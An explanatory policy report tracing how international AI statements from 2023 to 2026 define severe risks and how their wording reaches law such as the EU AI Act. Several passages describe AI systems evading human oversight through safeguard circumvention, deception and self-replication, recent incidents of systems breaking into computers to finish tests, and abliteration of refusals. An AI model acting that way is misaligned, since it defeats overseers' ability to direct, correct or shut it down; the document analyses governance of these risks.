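# How voluntary international statements define severe AI risk, and how their wording becomes law

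## Voluntary commitments, binding rules and the language of AI risk

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have signed a series of international statements about the most capable AI systems, none of which a court can enforce. The signatories name the kinds of harm they consider gravest, such as AI help with building biological weapons, or an AI system that people can no longer correct or shut down. Lawmakers in several parts of the world have since adopted some of these categories, occasionally almost word for word.

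One phrase about weapons shows how this happens. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). The companies promised, among other things, to red-team their new models, which means having people deliberately attack a system to find out what harm it could do. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they would give significant attention to the ways in which AI can "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use" for biological, chemical and radiological weapons. The fear was that an AI model might supply the knowledge needed to build such a weapon, which few people have.

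A year later, the phrase appeared in the AI Act, the EU's general statute on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Commission. *Recital 110* of the Act refers to lower barriers to entry, "including for weapons development, design acquisition, or use". The wording almost certainly came through the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a voluntary code from seven large industrial democracies, which added nuclear weapons to the list and dropped the comma after "design". Inflection, one of the seven White House companies, praised the code in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* for building on the July commitments.

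The phrase got into the statute in about a year, but only in a recital, a paragraph that stands before the articles of an EU law and explains their purpose. Recitals do not bind anyone on their own, though authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the 2026 amendments to the Act.

### Promises, soft law and binding law

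A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write code, answer chemistry questions and draft a contract. Signatories have defined the frontier in slightly different ways. The White House commitments that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 because OpenAI had already released it. That November, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England agreed on a definition that covers models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced ones of the day, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Under either definition, a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it now, so a legislator who wants a stable rule needs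 another measure, often the amount of computation used in training.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise, by a state or a company, that no court can enforce as such. Soft law is lawyers' term for norms that states or international organisations write down together but choose not to make legally binding. Binding law includes statutes, EU regulations and treaties in force. Breaking any of these is a legal wrong, and if the law is a statute, an authority can usually act on the breach.

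Soft law can involve a great deal of procedure. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) concerns a statement that governments were about to endorse at a summit in Paris. The European Commission had told the Council, where the member states' governments sit, that the statement would be a "non-binding instrument". Even so, the Council formally authorised the Commission to negotiate in December 2024, and national delegations discussed drafts at three meetings in January. The member states' ambassadors then had to agree before the Commission could endorse the result for the Union. This much procedure for a text with no legal force suggests that governments expect others to quote its wording back to them.

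Governments and companies expected further rules to follow the early commitments. The White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended to keep them in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. While working on more lasting rules, the G7 governments asked developers to follow the Hiroshima code.

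People dispute whether such promises help bring about law or take its place. In September 2026 a coalition of American advocacy groups wrote to the leaders of the US Senate (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). The groups granted that recent company promises on transparency were a step forward, but objected that such promises "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for safety standards that the government sets and can enforce. Recital 110 is some evidence that promises help bring about law, since EU lawmakers drew on earlier ones. The evidence is fairly weak, because the lawmakers copied only a description of a danger there, with no duty attached.

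### Category, threshold and consequence

A rule about dangerous AI needs a risk category, a threshold and a consequence, which are easy to confuse. A risk category is a named kind of harm or dangerous capability, such as help with chemical weapons. A threshold is the point at which there is too much of that harm or capability. A consequence is what somebody must do once the threshold is reached. For a river, the category is flooding, the threshold is a mark on the gauge, and the consequence is that people must leave their houses.

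*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opens with a similar comparison and describes thresholds as "pre-defined points above which additional mitigations are deemed necessary". This definition makes the consequence part of the threshold, but negotiators often agree on only one of the two, so it helps to treat them separately.

The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*, from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, names a category of severe risk but sets no threshold or required response. Ministers recognised that a frontier AI model could pose "severe risks" if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons, but they gave no figure or test for how much assistance is meaningful. They planned to identify thresholds later with companies, academics and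 civil society, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. They also did not specify what a developer must do on finding that its model has such an ability. A company whose model gives a novice modest help with a nerve agent could not tell from the statement whether it may release the model.

The public presentation of the Seoul statement made it easy to miss that the agreement did not itself set any thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* accurately said that countries were agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. Computer Weekly's headline, *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*, sounded firmer than what the ministers had agreed, although the article noted that the statement lacked specificity.

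The day before, sixteen companies had gone further, at least in writing, by signing the pledge published in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). More joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework setting out which risks it tests for, where its thresholds lie and what it does when a model reaches them. According to the UK government's summary, the frameworks would explain when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable", and a company that could not keep the risk below that threshold would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". That consequence is strict, but each company sets its own threshold, with advice from its home government where appropriate, and nobody outside the company can use the pledge to force it to stop.

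### The main texts from 2023 to 2026

- 21 July 2023: seven companies make their voluntary commitments at the White House.
- 30 October 2023: the G7 countries issue the Hiroshima code, eleven actions for AI developers, which also appears as the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023).
- 1 November 2023: the UK government (2023) announces the Bletchley Declaration, with the support of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU.
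- 21 and 22 May 2024: in Seoul, sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and 27 countries and the EU sign the ministerial statement a day later.
- 10 and 11 February 2025: governments meet in Paris and endorse the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which covers civil uses of AI only.
- July 2025: the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appears, which companies may sign and follow to show that they comply with the AI Act.
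- 18 and 19 February 2026: governments meet in New Delhi for the AI Impact Summit, and 86 countries and two international organisations endorse its declaration, by the count in Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).
- 21 September 2026: leaders and ministers from 20 countries, with the president of the European Commission, put their names to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).
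- 9 November 2026: nine governments and nine companies sign the text that stands in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

Some of the names are easy to confuse. Two of these texts come from Paris, 21 months apart, and the later one has two titles, one of which is the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Countries are also still joining the September Call. In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries a day after it appeared.

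Unlike the other items in the list, the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet binding duties. Those duties come from the AI Act, and a company that declines to sign the Code must meet them some other way.

Attention to severe risk dipped in the middle of this period. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *India, China, over 50 other countries sign declaration*, reported from the Paris summit of February 2025 that discussion of AI risks had been sidelined and that the United States and the United Kingdom had not signed the declaration. A year later, the participants in the AI Impact Summit (2026) took note of voluntary projects on access to AI, skills and energy use, but named no severe risk. The closest they came was to say that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important.

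The tone changed in September 2026, when leaders pointed in the President of the Republic of Finland's Call to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. In November the signatories in Paris again singled out dangerous misuse, including in cyberattacks and in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) field. They also named loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. They cited the Hiroshima process and the Seoul company commitments as groundwork.

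Statements that more governments sign sometimes include less about danger, but not always. Nine governments signed the November declaration, which has several categories of severe risk, while the New Delhi statement has none and 86 countries signed it. At Bletchley, however, the United States and China both accepted language about "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

The governments and companies that did not sign may be a better guide to how far the November promises reach. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google, Meta or Amazon, which had all made the White House commitments in 2023. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft did sign. The developers that signed promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. But the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks effective enforcement, as Stanciuc (2026)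 reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

### Four routes into law

Lawmakers can copy wording from international statements, as they did in Recital 110. This saves them from negotiating a new description of the danger, because governments have already agreed on one. Copying also tends to carry over only the category of risk, because many of the statements contain little else that a lawmaker could copy.

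Legislators can also pass a statute in general terms and leave the detail to a code. Under the AI Act, companies have duties about systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models. The Code of Practice, which has a chapter on safety and security, describes how companies can meet those duties. Experts can write and revise technical thresholds in a code more easily than a parliament can amend an act.

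A legislature can also make companies keep their own promises, as California did in 2025 when it required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The company still chooses its own threshold and response, but failing to follow the framework breaches the statute, and the state can seek a penalty. Such a law depends heavily on what companies put in their frameworks, because vague commitments are hard to violate.

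Treaties are the remaining route, and they would require states to bind themselves as well as the companies on their territory. So far, the signatories of the September Call have only asked UN members to "explore" an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, meaning set levels of measured ability. They proposed these meetings without specifying which abilities would count or what levels would be too high.

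## How the international texts describe severe AI risk

Companies and governments had been writing lists of dangerous AI abilities since July 2023, so the leaders who signed the September Call could draw on existing ones. The lists overlap a good deal, but the wording of almost every risk changes from one text to the next. These differences affect which models a law would cover if it borrowed a phrase from one of the texts.

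### From five risks to seven

In the White House text, the seven companies promised to give "significant attention" to five things when red-teaming their models:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as lower barriers to making or using weapons
- cyber capabilities, such as help with finding and exploiting flaws in software
- the effects of a model's interaction with other systems and its use of tools, including the capacity to control physical systems
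- the capacity of models to copy themselves, or "self-replicate"
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

This is a list of things for testers to examine. The companies did not rank the five items or describe any of them as severe, so unfair treatment of some job applicants appears alongside help with building a weapon. The third item is hardly a harm. The companies wanted testers to examine what a model can do with access to, for example, the controls of a chemical plant that it cannot do in a chat window.

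Only the cyber item has a caveat. The companies noted that such capabilities "could also have useful defensive applications", since programmers and attackers both need to find flaws in software. A company that discovered strong hacking abilities in its model could therefore reasonably decide to keep them.

The companies included radiological weapons, such as a bomb that scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, but omitted nuclear weapons without giving a reason. They also omitted loss of control. The closest risk they included is self-replication, since people would struggle to shut down a model that had copied itself onto machines they did not know about, but the companies named only the ability and did not say why it would be dangerous.

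Three months later the G7 governments kept the five items in the same order and expanded the list to seven. They added nuclear weapons to the first item and mentioned that barriers to weapons could fall "including for non-state actors", such as terrorist groups. The word "including" means that help for a government's weapons programme still counts. They renamed the cyber item "offensive cyber capabilities" but kept the caveat about defence. They added interference with critical infrastructure to the item on tools, and "training other models" to the item on self-replication. They did not explain this last addition, and none of the later texts repeats it. Presumably they were worried about models that produce their own successors with little human involvement.

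The G7 also split societal risk into two items. The first covers bias, discrimination and breaches of the law, including privacy law. The second covers threats to democratic values and human rights, such as disinformation. It also mentions privacy again, apparently because delegations each wanted to keep their preferred wording.

In the seventh item, which is new, the G7 asked developers to consider whether one event could set off "a chain reaction" with effects on up to "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". No other passage in these texts gives such a concrete size for the harm. The drafters did not describe how the chain reaction would start, so both a failing power grid and a run on the banks would fit the description.

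The G7 text is weaker in one respect than the text it was based on, because "significant attention" became attention "as appropriate". But the G7 governments also wrote in their introduction that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that "facilitate terrorism" or "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", and called such uses "not acceptable". This is the closest any of the 2023 texts comes to a prohibition, although the governments did not say how large a risk has to be to count as substantial.

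### Misuse and control at Bletchley

The Bletchley Declaration came out two days after the Hiroshima code, and its drafters dropped the long list of risks. British officials had already proposed concentrating on two categories in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a guide to the summit's scope. "Misuse risks" arise when AI helps a bad actor carry out a biological attack, a cyberattack or interference with critical systems. The officials described "loss of control risks" less clearly, as coming from advanced systems that people "would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions". They said they did not want to play down misinformation, bias or mass automation, but thought that other bodies, such as the OECD and the G7, were already dealing with them.

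In the declaration itself, which the UK government published, the pair became "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means, roughly, that a system pursues what its makers and users want. The Bletchley governments sorted risks by whether anyone intended the harm, whereas the companies and the G7 had sorted them mostly by the kind of harm. If a terrorist asks a model for help and gets it, that is misuse, because the model has done as it was told. It is an issue of control when a model works around its operators' instructions to finish a task, since nobody intended the result.

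Some harms fit neither category. A bank whose software turns down loan applicants because of their postcode need not be misusing the software and has not lost control of it. The declaration covers such harms in an earlier paragraph on AI in general, where governments listed fairness, bias and privacy among the issues to address. The paragraph on frontier AI contains only one societal risk, disinformation, which the governments feared frontier systems might "amplify".

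The Bletchley Declaration omits much of the Hiroshima list. It does not contain the word "weapon" or mention chemical, radiological or nuclear risks, self-replication or critical infrastructure. The governments named cybersecurity and biotechnology as the two domains of special concern. They also softened the British wording from "loss of control" to "issues of control". In return, they agreed to refer to possible catastrophic harm, the strongest description of the stakes in any of these texts.

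In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, offered an explanation for some of these choices. He said agreement on biosecurity should be fairly easy, because nearly all the countries at the summit had already joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Cybersecurity was harder. Many American specialists worried chiefly about China, which Britain had made an effort to invite, and Frank observed that the discussion seemed to stay on the threat from non-state actors. The declaration contains no such limit and did not need one, because it mentions cybersecurity in a single word.

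The narrow scope annoyed people who cared more about present harms. Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, asked in a speech in London whether it is not "existential for him" when an elderly man loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. Frank also reported civil society groups' complaint that large companies had taken over the meaning of AI safety. This objection has some force if the declaration is read as a general account of AI risk, but the British had never said their summit would provide one.

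In the chair's statement from Bletchley, the UK government recorded participants' view that misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability were "particularly pressing". But according to CSIS, participants also regarded the AI systems of the time as "relatively easily controlled", so they do not seem to have thought that control was an immediate problem.

### The Seoul Ministerial Statement

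Two groups of governments issued statements in Seoul in May 2024, and only the second named any severe risk. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, which the Australian government reprinted with the summit's other texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders referred only to a "broad spectrum of opportunities and challenges". Ministers met the next day and issued a much more detailed statement.

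In paragraph 1.3 of the AI Seoul Summit statement, ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model's capability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. In paragraph 1.4 they added a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", including by circumventing safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by replicating and adapting itself without explicit human approval.

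The ministers did not define "severe". They wrote that severe risks "could be posed" by these two kinds of ability, which does not rule out others.

"Meaningfully" excludes trivial help. A model that repeats a school textbook's account of nerve agents gives a would-be poisoner some help, but it hardly changes what that person can do. To find out whether help is meaningful, a tester has to compare people who have the model with people who do not. When Frank wrote about Bletchley, researchers at the RAND Corporation were already making a similar comparison for biological weapons, between what language models could provide and what anyone could find with an ordinary internet search. The ministers did not say which comparison to use. Help that would be worthless to a trained chemist might be very useful to a beginner, so the same model could pass or fail depending on whom the tester has in mind.

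The word "non-state" limits paragraph 1.3 to help for terrorists, criminals and lone individuals. The paragraph doesn't cover a model that speeds up a government's secret weapons programme, although governments have built by far the largest chemical and biological arsenals. The ministers may have thought that existing law dealt with states, since the same paragraph affirms the importance of the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. The Hiroshima code had used the phrase only in an example, but the Seoul text uses it to limit the category. An armed group secretly funded by a government would be a difficult case.

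The list of steps is broader. It is enough for a model to help someone acquire a weapon or use one that somebody else has made.

"Propensity" appears in paragraph 1.4 but not in 1.3, and the difference is justified. A capability is what a model can do when someone tries to make it do it, while a propensity is what it tends to do without being asked. With a chemical weapon, a person supplies the intention, and the model only has to be able to help. With evasion of oversight, the intention, if it can be called that, may come from the model, so its propensities matter as well as its capabilities.

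Because the ministers wrote "or", either capability or propensity is enough. A model that could copy itself off its developer's servers but has never tried would count, and so would one that keeps trying to disable its monitoring and fails. Testers measure capability by instructing the model to try as hard as it can to do the harmful task, but to measure propensity they have to watch what it does in realistic situations, preferably without it detecting the test.

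Paragraph 1.4 also changed the meaning of two older risks, self-replication and deception. The companies at the White House had listed self-replication as a concern by itself. The ministers in Seoul included it only as a way of escaping oversight, and only when no human had explicitly approved it. An AI system that starts ten copies of itself because its operator wants a job done faster does not qualify. At Bletchley, governments had been concerned with deceptive content that people might take for real, such as faked videos. In Seoul they meant a model that deceives the people who supervise it, so paragraph 1.4 would not cover mass election propaganda, however harmful.

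"Without appropriate mitigations" means that an assessor should judge the danger as it would be if safeguards were absent. Safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers and restricting who can use it. A model with dangerous knowledge of nerve agents therefore poses a severe risk in the ministers' sense even if it refuses to discuss them. The developer can still argue that its safeguards make the model acceptable to release.

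The ministers did not make clear whether risk should be assessed with or without safeguards. In paragraph 1.2 they listed "implemented safeguards" among the criteria for assessing risk, but in paragraph 1.3 they wanted capabilities measured "in context and without appropriate mitigations". They probably intended two assessments, one of the model with its safeguards and one without them, but they did not say so. They also did not explain what makes a mitigation appropriate.

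Even the phrase "model or system" matters, because a system is a model together with the software and tools around it, and one may be dangerous where the other is not. The earlier White House item about tool use reappears here as part of how to assess a risk.

The ministers did not name cyberattacks or nuclear and radiological weapons as severe risks. The omission of cyberattacks is more surprising, because both 2023 lists included them and the Bletchley governments had been "especially concerned" about cyber risk. A criminal's use of a model to break into a hospital's network would fit neither of the two descriptions from Seoul. The ministers gave no explanation, so one can only guess at the reasons. The caveat about defensive uses may have made agreement difficult. The subject may also have remained awkward between rival powers, since China, which did not sign, took part in the Seoul discussions,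 according to the UK government.

The ministers cited UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and their means of delivery, out of the hands of non-state actors. Their own sentence also focuses on non-state actors and mentions means of delivery, but it omits nuclear weapons.

The main text of the UK government's press release left out qualifiers that the ministers had agreed on. It described the first severe risk as "helping malicious actors to acquire or use chemical or biological weapons", which omits "meaningfully" and could well include states among the actors. The agreed phrase appeared only in the notes at the end.

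### The summit statements from Paris and New Delhi

The statement from the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, includes neither the thresholds the Seoul ministers had hoped for nor any mention of severe risks. In the version sent to EU delegations three days before the summit, participants in the AI Action Summit praised the work at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They then promised to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", the only risks they named as such. The text does not mention weapons, cyberattack, misuse or loss of control. The participants wrote at more length about digital divides, concentrated markets, jobs and energy.

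Before the Paris summit opened, Transformer's *Leaked* (2025), an article in an AI policy newsletter, included a draft of the statement dated 30 January and a complaint from the campaigner Andrea Miotti that the statement had "absolutely nothing about the global security risks" of superintelligent AI. The complaint was accurate. The statement did not contain the Seoul categories, but nobody in Paris withdrew them, so a government that wanted to keep using them could still point to the sentence of praise.

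The New Delhi declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026), issued a year later, has even less about severe risk. It mentions "potential security aspects" without specifying whose security or what might threaten it. The same sentence recognises the importance of "security in AI systems", which normally means protecting the systems from attackers, so a reader could take the whole passage to be about preventing theft and tampering.

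Some press coverage made the declaration sound more specific than it was. According to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, participants struck "a cautious tone on AI safety risks", from misinformation and surveillance to new pathogens, but the declaration mentions none of the article's examples. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the news agency AFP that the result was "another round of generic voluntary promises". She took the support of the United States, which had withheld it in Paris, as a sign that the industry approved. The United States may simply have found the text easy to accept because it names no danger, which would also help explain why the official list of endorsements now includes 90 countries, Russia and Iran among them.

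### The two texts of autumn 2026

In the September Call, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, leaders again wrote about risk but no longer listed specific kinds. They referred to "serious risks to safety and security" and cited the recent incidents of AI systems getting around safeguards and exploiting vulnerabilities. They did not mention weapons or societal harms.

Each part of this description has a precedent in earlier texts. The Seoul ministers had listed "safeguard circumvention" among the things a model might do, and the White House companies had listed help with exploiting vulnerabilities. But the companies in 2023 had described AI that helped someone carry out an attack, while the leaders were now describing systems that exploited vulnerabilities themselves. Bletchley's two categories do not separate such cases very well. When a system breaks into a computer in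 order to finish a test, the result is a cyber intrusion that no person intended. Such a system is also quite unlike the "relatively easily controlled" systems of three years earlier.

The leaders said that AI must remain under "human direction, oversight and control". They mentioned "capability thresholds" but did not include the two kinds of ability that the Seoul ministers had named. The ministers had postponed setting thresholds.

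Seven weeks later, the signatories of the Paris Declaration named risks again. They agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models. In the Dutch government text, the framework focuses on two kinds of risk. One is "dangerous misuse", with the cyber and CBRN fields as examples. The other comes from "growing autonomy or model misalignment", and the signatories count loss of control as part of it. The Élysée published the same text under the name Paris Call.

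This text repeats Bletchley's two categories of risk and expands both. Cyber risk, which was absent from the Seoul statement, returns and is listed first. Nuclear and radiological risks appear for the first time since the Hiroshima code. The term "loss of control" appears for the first time, three years after the British proposed it and accepted milder wording. The signatories also gave two causes for it, where Bletchley had given one. People may lose control of a model because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something its developers did not want. They may also hand over so much work, at such speed, that they can no longer follow it, even if the model is trying to do what they asked. "Growing autonomy" seems to cover this second case.

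In November, the signatories dropped most of the qualifiers. The new wording omits "meaningfully", so any dangerous misuse counts, and "non-state", so misuse by governments counts too. Instead of "severe", the signatories wrote of "serious harm", "large-scale damages" and "cascading systemic risks", the last of which recalls the chain reaction in the Hiroshima code. They also dropped the September term "capability thresholds". Stanciuc noted the next day that "there are no shared risk limits".

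In a separate passage on developers, the declaration covers the removal of safeguards, "including abliteration", a technique for editing a model's internal workings so that it stops refusing requests. Anyone with enough skill can apply it to a model whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are free to download. Such a model may well end up "without appropriate mitigations", in Seoul's phrase, after its release.

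What counts as circumventing safeguards can also depend on who is acting. In 2023 the White House companies agreed to share information about "attempts to circumvent safeguards", presumably meaning attempts by users to trick a model into answering. In Seoul and in the September Call, the models were the ones circumventing safeguards. In November the signatories used the same words for people who tamper with a model. A lawmaker who borrows "circumvention of safeguards" without saying who does it could mean a jailbreak, an escape attempt or an edited copy of a model, and each would need a different remedy.

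### What has lasted since 2023

The table compares the risks that the signatories named. Where they used a narrower or vaguer term, the cell gives it.

| Text | Chemical and biological | Nuclear and radiological | Cyber | Loss of control | Self-replication | Manipulation | Societal harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Yes | Radiological only | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
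| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, and training other models | Disinformation | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Biotechnology" | No | Yes | "Issues of control" | No | Deceptive content, disinformation | Yes, mostly apart from frontier risks |
| AI Seoul Summit ministers, May 2024 | Yes, for non-state actors | No | No | Evading human oversight | As a way to evade oversight | As a way to evade oversight | In general terms, not as a severe risk |
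| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | No | No | No | No | No | "Information integrity" | Inequality, jobs, market concentration |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | No | No | "Security aspects" | No | No | No | Energy and resource use |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | No | No | Break-ins by AI systems | Yes, in general terms | No | No | Unequal access to benefits |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

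Biological risk appears more consistently than any other specific danger. Five of the eight texts include it in some form, and two of the other three include no severe risk. The wording ranges from "biotechnology" to the long sentence from Seoul, but whenever governments agreed to name particular domains, they included biological risk. Frank's explanation, that most states had already renounced biological weapons, probably still holds. A government that has promised never to make these weapons gives up very little by declaring that AI should not help terrorists make them.

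The two earliest lists did not include loss of control. Since Bletchley, it has appeared in every text that mentions severe risk, though the wording changes each time. The distinction between misuse and loss of control has also lasted. It may be the most useful thing the Bletchley governments agreed on, even if the incidents of 2026 fit it badly. Cyber risk has appeared nearly as consistently, with the major exception of Seoul.

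Other risks have been added and removed over time. Governments added nuclear weapons in October 2023, dropped them within days and restored them three years later. Self-replication was first a separate item, then one of several ways of evading oversight, and was then removed. It could still count as loss of control in the November text, but there is no longer any wording that specifically calls for developers to test for it. Bias and discrimination appeared alongside weapons in the first two lists but not since. Governments still discuss such harms, mostly in statements with little or nothing about catastrophe.

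The Seoul qualifiers do not appear in any of the later statements. The November statement covers more kinds of danger than the Seoul statement and leaves more to the judgment of whoever applies it. For example, a model that saves a state laboratory a few hours of reading about nerve agents falls outside the Seoul wording, both because the help is slight and because the laboratory belongs to a state. It might fall within the November wording if someone considers the use dangerous.

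## How the statements are drafted and what they oblige anyone to do

Officials must have settled nearly all of the statement that ministers agreed in Seoul on 22 May 2024 before that day, as they do for most summits. The statement runs to well over a thousand words, and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) carried the agreed text at 13:40 GMT, late the same evening in Seoul.

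Usually the host government writes a first draft and sends it to the governments it hopes will sign. Their officials go through it line by line, and disputed words stay in square brackets until one side concedes. A government whose signature the host badly wants can get a phrase softened or cut by refusing to accept it. A government the host can do without has to accept the text as it is or not sign.

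Officials rarely publish these exchanges. No public drafting record shows who wanted Britain's "loss of control" changed to "issues of control" at Bletchley, or who wanted cyberattacks left out of the ministers' severe risks in Seoul. South Korea has described the process from a host's point of view, though for a 2021 summit on green growth. Seven participants, reportedly including Britain and Germany, had refused to sign that summit's declaration. According to Lee, in *Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, the ministry replied that this was a political declaration adopted "under the leadership of our country, the host nation", and that Korean officials had balanced the views of rich and poor countries. It also counted the participation of the United States and China as an achievement. A host that measures success this way has a good reason to compromise on wording so that more countries sign.

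### Who signed and who stayed out

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications named 19 governments as main participants in the Seoul ministers' session on AI (*Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation*, 2024). The list includes China, which attended but did not sign the statement. Nine of the 27 countries that adopted the statement, including Italy and the Netherlands, are not on the list. They may have sent less prominent delegates or approved the text from home.

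MLex reported that China was not part of the agreements but gave no reason, and there is no public record of one. The ministers wanted much of the joint testing work to go through national AI safety institutes, and China announced its own rough equivalent only around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. This may have contributed to China's absence, but that is a guess. In September 2024 China also declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI at another summit in Seoul, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Five months later it signed the statement in Paris, so it was not refusing AI declarations on principle.

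The refusals of the United States and Britain to sign in Paris are better documented. CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs that did sign. A British spokesperson said the statement "didn’t provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that "excessive regulation" could stifle the AI industry (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*).

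France would have struggled to satisfy both governments, since Britain wanted firmer language on governance and the United States wanted less about governing together. It does not seem to have tried late in the process. *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, an opinion piece in Transformer, reports that the final statement was identical to the leaked draft of 30 January. When the draft leaked, in the week before the summit, Transformer already thought the United States was unlikely to sign. Participants came from more than 100 countries, and France could have lost some of the signatures it already had by reopening the text for the United States.

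In September 2026, Norway and Finland largely avoided this problem by starting with governments that agreed with them. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control together and urged other leaders to join, as Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026) reported in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK. A government that disliked the wording could stay away without holding up anyone else, and many stayed away. Stanciuc found that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not joined a day after publication. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency, which might explain why he did not join the Call.

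Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration in November. The United States and China did not, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, according to Stanciuc. According to the Dutch government's published list, only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both autumn texts. Germany, Spain, Singapore and the president of the European Commission signed in September but not in November. No drafting record for either text is public, so the reason is unclear. These governments may have objected to something, or France may not have asked them to sign.

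The American government does sign AI declarations on subjects it favors. That same November, it and nine partners signed one on protecting AI supply chains, which includes five working groups but no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*). Its absence from the two texts on control matters more than most countries' would, because American and Chinese companies build most of the strongest models and their home governments are best placed to regulate them.

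### How international law identifies a treaty

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", "whatever its particular designation". Calling a text a declaration, a communiqué or a call therefore does not settle whether it binds anyone. Lawyers take "governed by international law" to mean that the states intended to create legal rights and duties. Negotiators can remove the doubt by stating that the text creates no legal obligations, but neither the Seoul ministers nor the November signatories did so. A court would have to infer their intention from the wording and the circumstances.

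In *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* (1978), the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, considered whether Greece could rely on a joint communiqué to bring a case against Turkey over rights to the seabed. The two prime ministers had issued the unsigned communiqué to the press in Brussels in May 1975, and it recorded their decision that the Court should resolve the dispute. The judges knew of no rule that prevents a joint communiqué from being a binding agreement. They looked "above all to its actual terms" and to the circumstances in which the prime ministers drew it up, and concluded that the two men had not agreed to let one country bring the case alone.

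In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994) the Court reached the opposite result about another informal document. The foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia had signed the minutes of a meeting in Doha in December 1990. Qatar and Bahrain were in dispute over islands and waters, and the minutes gave the Saudi king until May 1991 to find a settlement, after which the parties could go to the Court. Bahrain's minister later said he had never meant to conclude a binding agreement. The Court thought it unnecessary to ask what he had meant, because he had signed a text listing commitments his government had accepted, some for immediate application, and could not afterwards call it a mere political understanding.

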